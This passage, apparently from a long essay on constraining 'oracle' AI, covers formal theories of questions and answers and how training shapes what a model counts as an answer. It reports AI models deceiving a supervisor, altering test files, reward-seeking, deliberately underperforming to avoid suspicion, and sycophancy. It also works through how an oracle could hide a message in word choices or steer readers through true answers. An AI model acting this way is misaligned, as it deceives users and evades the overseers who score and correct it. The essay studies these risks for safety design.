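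Both problems also affect proposals to attach proofs to everyday AI outputs. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose proof-carrying output, in which an AI returns an answer with a machine-checkable proof. A named authority, such as a regulator, publishes a test φ that a computer can always decide. An input x and an output y comply if φ(x, y) = 1. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the specification, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker, so that nobody can later deny what happened or alter the record. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculation, self-driving vehicles and recommendations.

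For the bridge, the input could be a signed survey that gives its strength as 66 tonnes, and φ could accept YES only if the load is at most the strength divided by 1.5. The limit is then 44 tonnes, and the oracle can prove that a 40-tonne lorry is within it. The proof guarantees that YES follows from the survey and the formula. If rust has reduced the bridge's strength to 35 tonnes since the survey, the proof is still valid, but the bridge may collapse. Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude the authenticity of inputs, the correctness of specifications and free-form prose from the scope of their method.

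φ determines how much freedom the oracle keeps. A tax calculation may have only one compliant result, in which case the oracle can only give it or fail to answer. If a thousand different recommendations satisfy φ, the choice among them can carry almost 10 bits. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the approach to an agent's actions, each of which would need a certificate that it satisfies an agreed condition. Such a certificate doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, but people still have to choose the condition.

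Compared with pixel rules and answer rules, lists and verifiers give designers an exact test and a way to count the outputs the oracle can still choose between. The count is an upper limit on what the oracle can communicate only if the physical barriers block every other route. Neither the test nor the count shows that the symbols answer the right question. In the bridge example, φ uses only weight and strength, but the engineer may also have been asking about a lorry that brakes halfway across.

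## What counts as a question and as an answer

The strongest argument for a semantic rule such as "Give an answer to the question" is that an oracle can't obey it without telling the engineer something about her bridge. It could obey a pixel rule, or choose from a list of permitted strings, and tell her nothing. The semantic rule describes what the designers want, so it excludes bribes and threats, which are speech acts other than answering, even when they use only permitted pixels. It also covers questions that nobody foresaw, and it applies equally to different displays of the same answer, which the engineer would treat alike.

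These rules depend on someone being able to say what counts as an answer. Linguists and philosophers have exact definitions for some kinds of question, but Groenendijk and Stokhof report in their handbook chapter *Questions* that the field has no generally acknowledged standard framework.

### Three theories of questions

Suppose the engineer asks, "Which of the 20, 40 and 60 tonne lorries will the bridge carry?" and the bridge can carry up to 50 tonnes.

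Hamblin's *Questions in Montague English* (1973) proposed that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as its answers. A proposition is what a sentence states, and these theories represent it as the set of possible situations in which the sentence is true. The engineer's question has three such propositions, one for each lorry that the bridge might carry. Hamblin identifies the question with the set of all three, including the false proposition that the bridge will carry 60 tonnes.

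Karttunen (1977), in *Syntax and Semantics of Questions*, keeps only the true answers, which here are the propositions about the 20 and 40 tonne lorries. One of his reasons comes from the verb "tell". If John told Mary that Bill passed the test, he may have been wrong, but if he told her *who* passed, he told her the truth. Designers can use this difference, because "tell the engineer which lorries the bridge will carry" requires a true reply, while "give an answer" allows a false one.

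Karttunen admitted that he had no conclusive argument against Hamblin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the difference between their theories is inessential, because the set of possible answers determines the question's meaning in both. A more serious problem is that neither theory gives a general test for what belongs in that set. If somebody asks who is coming to dinner, both theories include "Paul is coming" but exclude "Only Paul and Nina are coming" and "Some girls from my class are coming", and the grounds for this aren't clear.

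Other theorists define an answer differently. If the question is who was president of the USA in 1978, most would accept the sentence "Jimmy Carter was the President" but not the name alone. Tichy accepts only the name. Braun even counts "Someone over three inches tall was the President" as a correct answer. An oracle that followed Braun's definition could obey the rule without telling people anything they wanted to know.

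In *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) treat a question as dividing the possible situations into non-overlapping cells that together cover every possibility. A complete answer picks one cell. An oracle that displayed every true answer in Karttunen's sense would show "20, 40" and leave the engineer to infer that the 60-tonne lorry would bring the bridge down. For a bridge too weak for any of the lorries, it would show a blank screen. A complete answer in Groenendijk and Stokhof's sense has to specify, for each of the three lorries, whether the bridge would hold.

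### The lorry question in cells

The bridge either will or won't carry each of the three lorries, so the question has 2³ = 8 cells. In one cell it carries none of them, in another only the 20-tonne lorry, and so on. A partial answer excludes at least one cell but leaves more than one, while an irrelevant reply excludes none.

The engineer already knows that a bridge that carries a heavy lorry will carry a lighter one, so she has excluded four combinations, such as carrying the 60 but not the 20. In the remaining four, the bridge carries none of the lorries, only the 20, only the 20 and the 40, or all three.

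| Reply | Cells left out of 8 | Cells left out of the engineer's 4 | For the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 20 and the 40, but not the 60" | 1 | 1 | complete |
| "It will carry the 60" | 4 | 1 | complete |
| "It will carry the 40" | 4 | 2 | partial |
| "It won't carry the 60" | 4 | 3 | partial |
| "Workers painted it in May" | 8 | 4 | irrelevant |

J is the set of situations that the engineer considers possible, and P is the set in which the reply is true. The reply is a complete answer for her if J ∩ P, the situations in both sets, isn't empty and lies inside a single cell. Whoever checks the reply therefore needs to know what she already believes. For someone who knows nothing about bridges, "It will carry the 60" is only a partial answer. The definition also doesn't require the reply to be true, so for this 50-tonne bridge the same reply is a complete but false answer for the engineer.

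"I don't know" rules out none of the possible answers, because it describes the oracle and not the bridge it was asked about. A strict rule that the oracle must answer would therefore forbid it to admit ignorance and push it to guess. Designers who want the oracle to be able to display UNKNOWN have to permit it separately.

### Questions that fit the definitions badly

"Have you stopped beating your wife?" is the standard example of a question with a false presupposition. The logicians Belnap and Steel define a presupposition as a statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. A man who has never beaten his wife can't truthfully say YES, and people will take NO as a confession. Suppose the engineer asks, "Has the bridge stopped cracking?" about a bridge that has never cracked. If designers divide the possibilities into "it has stopped" and "it hasn't stopped", the second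 includes bridges that never cracked. NO would then be true and complete, and she might close a sound bridge.

If a question wrongly assumes that something has cracked, the helpful reply is "It has never cracked." Most theorists call this a *corrective* answer, not a direct one, so a rule that permits only direct answers would forbid it. Designers can permit corrections without giving the oracle much extra freedom, because it may correct only assumptions the question makes and, if replies must be true, only those that are false.

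Conditional questions are harder. Suppose the engineer asks, "If we replace the deck, will the bridge carry the 60-tonne lorry?" and the oracle, expecting the council to refuse the money, replies, "You won't replace the deck." The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that such a reply dispels the issue without resolving it as intended. The basic cell theory can't distinguish dispelling an issue from resolving it as intended, and may count the reply as the complete true answer.

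Some questions can be answered with a single example. A tourist who asks, "Where can I buy a map?" needs only one shop, while a publisher planning deliveries may use the same words to ask for every shop that sells maps. Suppose there are three shops, each of which may or may not sell maps, so that there are eight cells, one for each combination. "The kiosk sells them" is a partial answer because it leaves only four cells. "The bakery doesn't" also leaves four, but it doesn't help the tourist. Linglib, a library of linguistic theories written in the proof language Lean, gives this as the reason the definition of a partial answer doesn't capture such questions.

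Linguists disagree about where the two readings come from. Karttunen thought they reflect how people use direct questions rather than a real ambiguity. In support, he noted that "John remembers who came although he doesn't remember that Mary came" sounds contradictory. But Moyer and Syrett (2018), in *Contextual, Lexical and Structural Factors Licensing Mention-Some Embedded Questions*, discuss "Mary knows where to find coffee", which most people would accept if she knew of a single café. According to Linglib's summary, Xiang (2022) attributes the one-example reading mainly to grammar, particularly the word "can". Roelofsen and Dotlačil (2023), in *Dynamic inquisitive semantics*, still treat the contrast as an open issue.

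An oracle's designers can avoid the dispute by having people write "name one" or "list all". But "name one" leaves the oracle a choice. If 50 shops sell maps, the choice of shop can carry log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits of information, and it also determines which shopkeeper gets the business.

Requests for advice fall largely outside these theories. Hamblin lists advice, along with commands and promises, among the uses of language that do not aim at truth. If the engineer asks how she should get the lorry across the river, the answer "Use the northern bridge" is a recommendation, so there is no cell of situations in which it is true. She could ask instead which route has the lowest chance of a collapse. That question has cells, but she must first decide that safety matters more than cost or speed. If she leaves that decision to the oracle, it chooses her goal as well as her route.

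Open questions such as "How could we design a better bridge?" don't come with ready-made alternatives. Somebody has to invent the answers, and people judge them as good or bad more than as true or false. This limits how useful the cell theory is to oracle designers, since new designs and plans are among the things people would most want from a very intelligent oracle.

### The list of atoms

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom imagine asking an oracle who will win an election and getting back a list of the positions of atoms. If the list is accurate and covers every ballot paper and newspaper in the country on the day after the vote, it is true only in situations where one particular candidate has won. The list is therefore a true and complete answer, even though no voter could work out the winner from it.

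One family of theories, inquisitive semantics, counts such replies as answers by design, because a reply is a proper answer if it resolves the issue that the question raises. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* (Ciardelli, 2017) argues for understanding questions through the conditions under which they are resolved, instead of through a set of basic answers. If a reply resolves the issue, every more informative reply does too, so the list of atoms qualifies, and so does "Yes, the bridge will hold, and here is how to make nerve gas." A rule that requires the oracle to resolve the question therefore makes it give enough information but does not limit what else it says.

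In Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, when two replies narrow down the cells equally well, the one that carries less additional information is better. "Smith will win" settles who will win the election and adds very little else, so it ranks well above the list of atoms. Designers who require the best available answer can exclude the list on this ground.

The ranking doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the list, because the voters' main problem is that they can't work out what follows from it. Representing a reply as a set of situations hides this problem, because it assumes the reader sees all the logical consequences. Groenendijk and Stokhof acknowledge that real speakers aren't perfect logicians. In discussing real conversations, they consider only replies that give the questioner an answer once she has interpreted them. The list fails this condition with a human reader but might meet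 it with another superintelligence, so a workable definition of an answer has to mention the reader.

### Grice's maxims and true answers that mislead

People usually learn more from a reply than its literal content. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this with his Cooperative Principle, according to which speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes four categories of more specific maxims. Quantity is about giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and Quality is about trying to say what is true. Relation has one maxim, "Be relevant." Manner is about how people say things, such as being brief and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

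Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, so a speaker can deceive them with true statements. *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example adapted from Solan and Tiersma. A man has pocketed someone's wallet. When the owner asks whether he knows where it is, the man says he saw it on the kitchen table earlier. This is true, but the owner will probably hear it as "No, but I saw it on the kitchen table," because a helpful person who knew more would have said so.

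A rule that required complete answers would rule out the thief's incomplete reply, but a complete answer can mislead in the same way. Suppose the bridge will carry the 40-tonne lorry, but the crossing will crack a beam, and the school bus behind it will fall into the river. YES is true, and it is complete because it picks one of the question's two cells. But the engineer would expect anyone who knew about the beam to mention it, so she concludes from YES that she has nothing to worry about.

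Grice's maxim of Quantity requires the warning, because she asked the question in order to get traffic across safely. Groenendijk and Stokhof's formal version of the maxim counts against it. They rank a plain "yes" above "yes, and something else is also true", because the addition goes beyond the question, and their version doesn't consider why she asked. Designers could permit any addition that serves her purpose, but then the oracle would have to judge what her purpose is, and it would have more room to raise other subjects. I think this is the most important trade-off in writing a semantic rule.

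A true reply can also lead to a false answer if the engineer has a false belief. Suppose she wrongly thinks that every bridge built by the firm Harris can carry 60 tonnes. If the oracle truthfully tells her that Harris built this one, she will conclude that it can carry the 60-tonne lorry, even if it can't. Groenendijk and Stokhof also describe the reverse, in which a false statement gives somebody a true answer. If the bridge is strong enough but Harris didn't build it, the lie "Harris built it" would lead her to the right conclusion. Catching both faults requires testing whether the reply is true and whether her final belief is true.

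Their stricter standard, that the reply should let her *know* the answer, excludes both. The reply must be true and, combined with what she knows, must settle the question without relying on her false beliefs. To apply this standard, the oracle or a checker needs to distinguish her knowledge from her false beliefs. The standard still permits the YES that leaves out the cracked beam, since she comes to know that the bridge will carry the lorry.

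The logician Åqvist analysed asking a question as commanding the hearer to cause the speaker to know the answer. An oracle with that command as its goal could use the screen to talk a driver into crossing the bridge while the engineer watched. She would learn the answer by watching, so designers have to specify that she must learn it from the content of the reply.

### Many wordings for one answer

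"The bridge will carry the lorry" and "The lorry is one that the bridge will support" are true in the same situations, so the cell theory treats them as one answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof say in a note that the choice between such sentences has to be based on Grice's maxim of Manner. They turned his other three categories into formal conditions but gave none for Manner. A rule that requires the best answer in their sense therefore lets the oracle choose the wording.

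An oracle's choice between equally good wordings can carry a lot of information. A reply of two or three sentences may easily offer ten independent choices between two equally good options, such as whether to write "lorry" or "truck", whether to write "will" or "can", and which lorry to mention first. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 wordings, or 10 bits per reply. Over 100 replies the oracle could send 1,000 bits, enough for a hidden message of 125 characters at 8 bits each, and every reply would be true, complete and relevant.

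The oracle could also influence the engineer through its choice of words. "The crossing has a 99% chance of success" and "The crossing has a 1% chance of failure" mean the same thing, but she may find the first more reassuring. An oracle could choose that wording every time if the lorry's crossing served its goals.

For some questions, designers can remove this freedom by writing one fixed sentence for each cell and letting the oracle choose only from these. This is a symbolic rule whose list comes from the meaning of the question. It works only when people can list the cells in advance, which they can't do when the question asks for an explanation or a new design.

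### What designers can use and what remains disputed

For yes-or-no questions and choices from a short list, the theories mostly agree on which replies settle the question. Designers can list the cells, permit UNKNOWN and corrections, and check whether a reply picks exactly one cell. They can do this without deciding whether a question is a set of answers or a division into cells. Relevance, level of detail and permissible simplification are much less settled.

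In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice called the questions that relevance raises "exceedingly difficult". Groenendijk and Stokhof define a relevant reply as one that gives at least a partial answer. Suppose the engineer asks whether the bridge will carry the lorry, and the oracle says, "If the north pier is granite, it will." This reply excludes neither YES nor NO, so their definition makes it irrelevant. Yet it may be very useful, because the engineer can phone someone who knows about the pier. Groenendijk and Stokhof concede that it is wrong to leave out such indirect answers.

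Almost any reply counts as relevant if it only has to give the questioner a new question whose answer would help with her original one. Suppose she asks whether the bridge will carry the lorry and is told that the church roof is blue. She can then ask, "If the church roof is blue, will the bridge carry the lorry?", and the answer will settle her original question. Groenendijk and Stokhof exclude such cases by requiring that she could expect somebody to know the answer to the new question without knowing the answer to the original one. They explain this condition informally, because stating it exactly would require a richer model of what people know about each other's knowledge.

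Relevance is even harder to define for questions that begin with "why". Bromberger tried to define correct answers to them by their logical form. His theory rules out the answer that a pole is 40 feet high because a taut 50-foot wire runs from its top to a point 30 feet from its base. Teller replied that it still allows a similar answer, that the pole is 40 feet high because such a wire *would* touch the ground there. Van Fraassen instead lets context determine which answers are relevant. If the engineer asks why the bridge collapsed, she may want to know why it fell when the bridge upstream didn't, or why it fell this year rather than last year. She may also want a physical cause or somebody's reasons for keeping it open. The oracle can't identify her question without determining which of these she means.

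The right level of detail also varies. *The pragmatics of questions and answers* (Potts, 2007) includes specificity and granularity among the factors that affect whether a reply resolves a question. If the engineer asks where the weak beam is, "under the deck" may be enough for a report but not for a repair crew. A description can also fail where a name would work, because "the beam that Harris replaced" identifies the beam only for somebody who knows which one Harris replaced.

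Even a yes-or-no answer can oversimplify. No bridge is certain to hold, so YES always leaves out some risk. Suppose the chance of a collapse is one in 100,000 per crossing. For a single crossing, most people would accept YES. If 100 lorries cross every day and the risks are independent, the chance of a collapse within a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)³⁶⁵⁰⁰, or about 31%, and the same YES would be badly misleading. Designers can set a threshold for bridges, but a medical question or an economic forecast would need a different one. A general-purpose oracle would have to learn from examples how much an expert may leave out.

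## Training an AI to apply the concept of an answer

Developers can train a model to answer questions without first defining what counts as an answer. They give it examples, score its replies and adjust it towards the replies that score well. A semantic rule taught this way works only if the model learns the concept of an answer that people have in mind, and some of the earliest writing on oracle AI gives reasons to doubt that it would.

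### The doubt about natural categories

Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that people can easily imagine an AI that "just answers questions" because they use their own minds as a model. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel as if you are pursuing a goal. But you wanted to answer, you owned a watch, and you had learned as an infant to turn your head and look at things. An AI has none of this background unless its designers or its training supply it.

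He compares the ordinary picture of the world to a computer file with labelled entries, such as whether a person is smiling. Physics has no such entries and no basic objects called questions, and he writes that "the way the programmers meant them" isn't "a natural category". A natural category is a grouping that a mind would form, whatever it cares about, because the grouping helps to predict the world. A superintelligence might group things differently, so the tiny users he imagines might fit its category of "answering questions" as well as the engineer at her screen does.

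Yudkowsky concludes that restricting an AI to answering questions as its programmers meant them is a large part of the problem that the oracle was supposed to avoid, though he doesn't conclude that an oracle is impossible. He adds that an oracle could correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" only if its builders had already solved the problem of making such an AI.

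Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom similarly call accuracy "AI-complete", a term for problems that nobody can solve without building an AI with general human-level intelligence. In their example, a list of atoms is an accurate reply to a question about an election, so designers also have to specify what the voters wanted to know. The obvious addition is to require accuracy "as we understand the terms". Armstrong and his coauthors find this circular, because an AI could obey it only if it already understood the terms as we do.

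### What language models changed

People can use the word "answer" to instruct a listener who already knows the language, even though any attempt to define the word from nothing is circular. Dictionaries are circular too, and they still help readers who know some of the words. Language models learn to predict text written by people, which includes a vast number of questions with their answers, so they pick up how people use the word "answer" before anyone gives them a rule that contains it.

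A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay nearly anticipated this in 2008. The commenter expected forecasting machines, which predict their next input from past data, to arrive before machines that answer questions, but thought it would be hard to ask a forecaster a question. It turned out to be easy, because developers can train the forecaster further on examples of helpful replies, and people can then type their questions in English.

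The label "AI-complete" is also less discouraging once designers have an AI with broad abilities, because the AI can do the interpreting itself. But this reply to the older doubt combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- The model has the everyday concept of an answer.
- Its training rewards replies for fitting that concept, and not for some other feature that usually goes with it.
- Its replies still fit the concept when a different reply would please somebody more or earn a higher score.

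There is good evidence that current models have the concept, or can at least apply closely related ones. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to sort a very large number of messages to chatbots by what the sender was asking for. Eight labels covered personal requests and a ninth covered everything else. For example, "Does this text mean that she is upset?" is a request for an interpretation, while "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" is a request for several to choose from. Two human experts independently labelled a sample of 219 messages.

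Gemini's labels matched one expert's 72% of the time and the other's 74% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini scored at least 0.67 with each expert. The experts scored 0.67 with each other, so Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Gemini was given definitions and examples of each label, but the definitions were in ordinary English and relied on terms such as "interpretation" and "judgment" that nobody had reduced to simpler terms.

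### Training rewards what the grader accepts

A model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two well-known cases. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right. A program that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. In both cases, the mistaken rule and the intended one gave the same results during training.

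A likely mistake is for a question-answering model to learn the rule "give the reply that the grader will accept", where the grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs in training. Suppose the grader marks replies about bridges by comparing them with an official table of load limits. An oracle that answers the question and an oracle that displays whatever the table supports will give the same replies for every bridge whose entry is correct. They will differ when the entry is wrong, and nobody can predict what the second oracle will do about a bridge that isn't in the table. People would most want an oracle for questions that they can't already look up or check.

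Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency *reward-seeking*. They measure it by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

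They therefore train the beliefs in, using about 4,600 invented memos, news articles and papers for each one. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, while the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of outputs with feature f, they compute

R(grader prefers f, developer doesn't) − R(developer prefers f, grader doesn't).

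A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Most comparisons use the log-odds of the rates, because a rate already close to 0 or 1 can't move much further in that direction.

The main subject was OpenAI's o3, at four points in one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents put two of those other authorities in conflict, so training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

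Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of about 300 trials in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
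| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one published example, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, described its own plan as "explicit deception", then used the tool without telling the user. It applied the concept of honesty correctly in its reasoning and then acted against it. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

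The 9% matters as much as the 87%. When both versions believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one, so an evaluator who saw only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

These figures come from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Because the run included no safety training, they don't measure how often a released model would behave this way. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the model in unintended ways, though Højmark and colleagues checked several alternative explanations and found none adequate.

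Two models showed a related effect. The research group Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks, and they had learned to pass by altering the test files. On the simplest coding tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of passing.

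Other developers' models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reading a model's written reasoning won't catch every case. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

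This evidence changes Yudkowsky's doubt but doesn't remove it. Højmark and colleagues argue that "user", "grader" and "developer" are natural abstractions, because any capable model benefits greatly from representing whoever talks to it, scores it and trains it. If they are right, what the programmers meant may be a fairly natural category for a system that programmers train. But what the grader will accept is then at least as natural a category, and training rewards the system more directly for tracking it. The researchers also acknowledge that much more training of this kind could reshape a model's concepts into ones that human text describes badly. An oracle trained that far might no longer share our concept of an answer, as Yudkowsky feared.

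### Pleasing people and guessing

Approval from users can also make replies less truthful. A *sycophantic* model agrees with people or flatters them more than the facts warrant. If the engineer writes that she has already told the driver to set off and asks the oracle to confirm that the bridge will hold, a sycophantic oracle is more likely to display YES.

Sycophancy also affects what people ask for next. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them or a balanced one that did neither. Requests for a personal judgement or decision made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Bias in either direction therefore led people to hand over slightly more of their decisions, though the gap didn't widen over the three weeks. The trial's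 designers instructed the chatbots to behave in these ways, so the results don't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary products.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please users above all. On three of four coding tests, the copy still slightly favored the grader over the user. They suggest that the original model already favored the grader and that the copy had learned its new preference only weakly.

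An oracle that doesn't know the answer will guess if it must always answer, but a strict rule against errors pushes it to display UNKNOWN every time. Developers can set the balance through the reward. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, UNKNOWN earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the oracle's best answer has a probability p of being right, displaying it is worth

p − (1 − p) · c,

which is greater than zero only when p > c / (1 + c). With c = 0 the oracle never loses by guessing. With c = 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 99 when it is more than 99% sure.

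A single value of c is a poor choice for the bridge, because a false YES could kill the driver, whereas a false NO only delays a delivery. Suppose the penalty is 99 for a false YES and 1 for a false NO. An oracle that is 80% sure the bridge will hold then displays UNKNOWN, and one that is 80% sure the bridge will fail displays NO. But the designers can set these penalties sensibly only if they know what the engineer will do with each reply, and designers of a general-purpose chatbot mostly don't know what users will do with its replies.

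Current training seems to favour committing to an answer. Cheng and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found language models are reluctant to express uncertainty and rarely ask for clarification where a person would. When a question leaves something out, a model tends to fill the gap and reply with confidence. Cheng and colleagues' own experiments suggest that one cause is the reward model, a program that scores replies in place of human judges. When they trained four small models to give fewer verdicts on personal questions, the models asked more clarifying questions, and a reward model scored them lower for it.

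### Published rules on wording and intention

AI companies now publish long semantic rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, explains that more capable models have to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. The new version rests on five values: staying true to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also explains how earlier conversations, stored memories and other context should inform a model's view of what somebody intends. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

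Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that deals most directly with wording and intention. In it, OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally, because it is of least use in cases its users didn't foresee. OpenAI also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the user's judgement with its own. Instead, OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and may raise these. For instance, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. It must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

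Suppose the bridge will hold the lorry, but the crossing will crack a beam on which the next vehicle depends. Under this approach, the oracle should display YES and mention the beam. It may not display NO, even if it concludes that the engineer would, on reflection, prefer the lorry to stay where it is. The rule lets the oracle add information that serves her purpose, which gives it considerable freedom, but doesn't let it change the answer for her own good.

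Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, takes a similar position, although Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too freely. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the goal behind the request and the unstated standards the person expects the reply to meet.

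Such documents are possible only because models already understand most of their terms. Neither company defines "intent" in a way that Yudkowsky's literal-minded machine could use. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier review of OpenAI's document, grants that language models are good at "do what I mean", but doubts that this ultimately lets designers avoid the problems with rules that Isaac Asimov explored in his fiction.

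The documents also leave many cases open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that forced models to choose between principles in such a document. They found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized different principles. Examples could settle some of these cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have answers that several principles support. Such examples therefore give a model little guidance on what to do when principles conflict. A model that learns the concept of a good reply from easy examples may extend it to hard cases in ways its developers didn't choose.

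Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". To measure compliance, OpenAI gives a model's replies to an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, whose instructions include the Spec. Staff check each scoring guide by writing sample replies, labelling them as compliant or not, and comparing their labels with the guide's results. This is a sensible check on the grader, but it can't show whether a model has adopted the rule or complies only because it has recognised a grader, and a reward-seeking model would do well on the test.

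Outsiders know even less. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that evaluations may miss what happens in extremely long conversations, and that models become harder to test as they get better at recognising their situation. Outsiders also can't always tell whether a published rule has been evaluated at all, or whether an incident is isolated or a sign of a wider problem.

### Whether a proper answer includes a verdict

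Training a model to give only proper answers requires choosing whose standard of "proper" to use. Cheng and colleagues studied this for personal questions such as "Should I do a PhD?" They call a reply "oracular", after the oracle at Delphi, if it gives the person an interpretation, a decision or a finished script. Telling the person to do the PhD is oracular, with or without reasons, but giving facts about PhD programmes or helping the person think the choice through is not.

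Under the formal theories of questions, a reply that lists considerations without reaching a conclusion doesn't settle the question, so at best it leads towards an answer. Cheng and colleagues think it is often the better reply, because personal questions may have no agreed right answer and people can lose practice in forming their own judgements. They didn't measure this loss, but they studied 140,834 messages that 52 volunteers donated from their own chat histories. When people asked personal questions, the odds that they asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year for the same person.

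The 198 participants' preferences clearly depended on the wording of the question. They saw pairs of replies, one oracular and one from a model trained to be less so. People asked for their immediate preference chose the less oracular reply 46% of the time. People asked which reply would better help them "develop their own interpretation" chose it 53.1% of the time, which is too close to an even split to show that they preferred it. When the 52 donors were asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, 6 leaned towards being told what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two.

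Models also differ in their guesses about what a user wants. When Cheng and colleagues had models first choose whether a user wanted a fast answer, self-discovery or lasting understanding, the large commercial ones chose the fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, while small models with downloadable weights chose it at most 8% of the time. "Will the bridge carry a 40-tonne lorry?" has a right answer whichever of these the engineer wants. But if she types "Should I send the lorry today?", an oracle trained to satisfy her first preference might display YES, while one trained as Cheng and colleagues recommend would show the load limit, the forecast and the cost of waiting, and leave the decision to her.

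## Effects that pass through the reader

In the bridge example, the engineer reads YES and phones the driver, and a 40-tonne lorry crosses the river. The oracle has directly changed only the pixels on its screen, and its answer is true and on the permitted list. The answer still causes the lorry to move, because the engineer acts on it.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider a spatial restriction that forbids an oracle from affecting anything outside a certain region, except through the content of its answers. The oracle couldn't tell anybody anything without this exception, but the exception also means that the restriction doesn't cover an answer's effects on the people who read it.

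A true answer can serve the oracle's goals as well as the reader's. Suppose the oracle would gain from an internet connection, and the engineer asks it to name a firm that could inspect the bridge. Several firms could, and the oracle names the one whose technicians also maintain the oracle's building and might carelessly connect it to the internet. If a question has only one true answer, an oracle that must be truthful can only give it or withhold it, so it is much less able to steer the engineer.

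### How well AI models persuade people

Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played an oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often, but both players were human. Researchers have since tested AI models on tens of thousands of people. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with a model instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. The researchers compare the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

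Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much conversations with 19 models changed the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made the models' claims less accurate.

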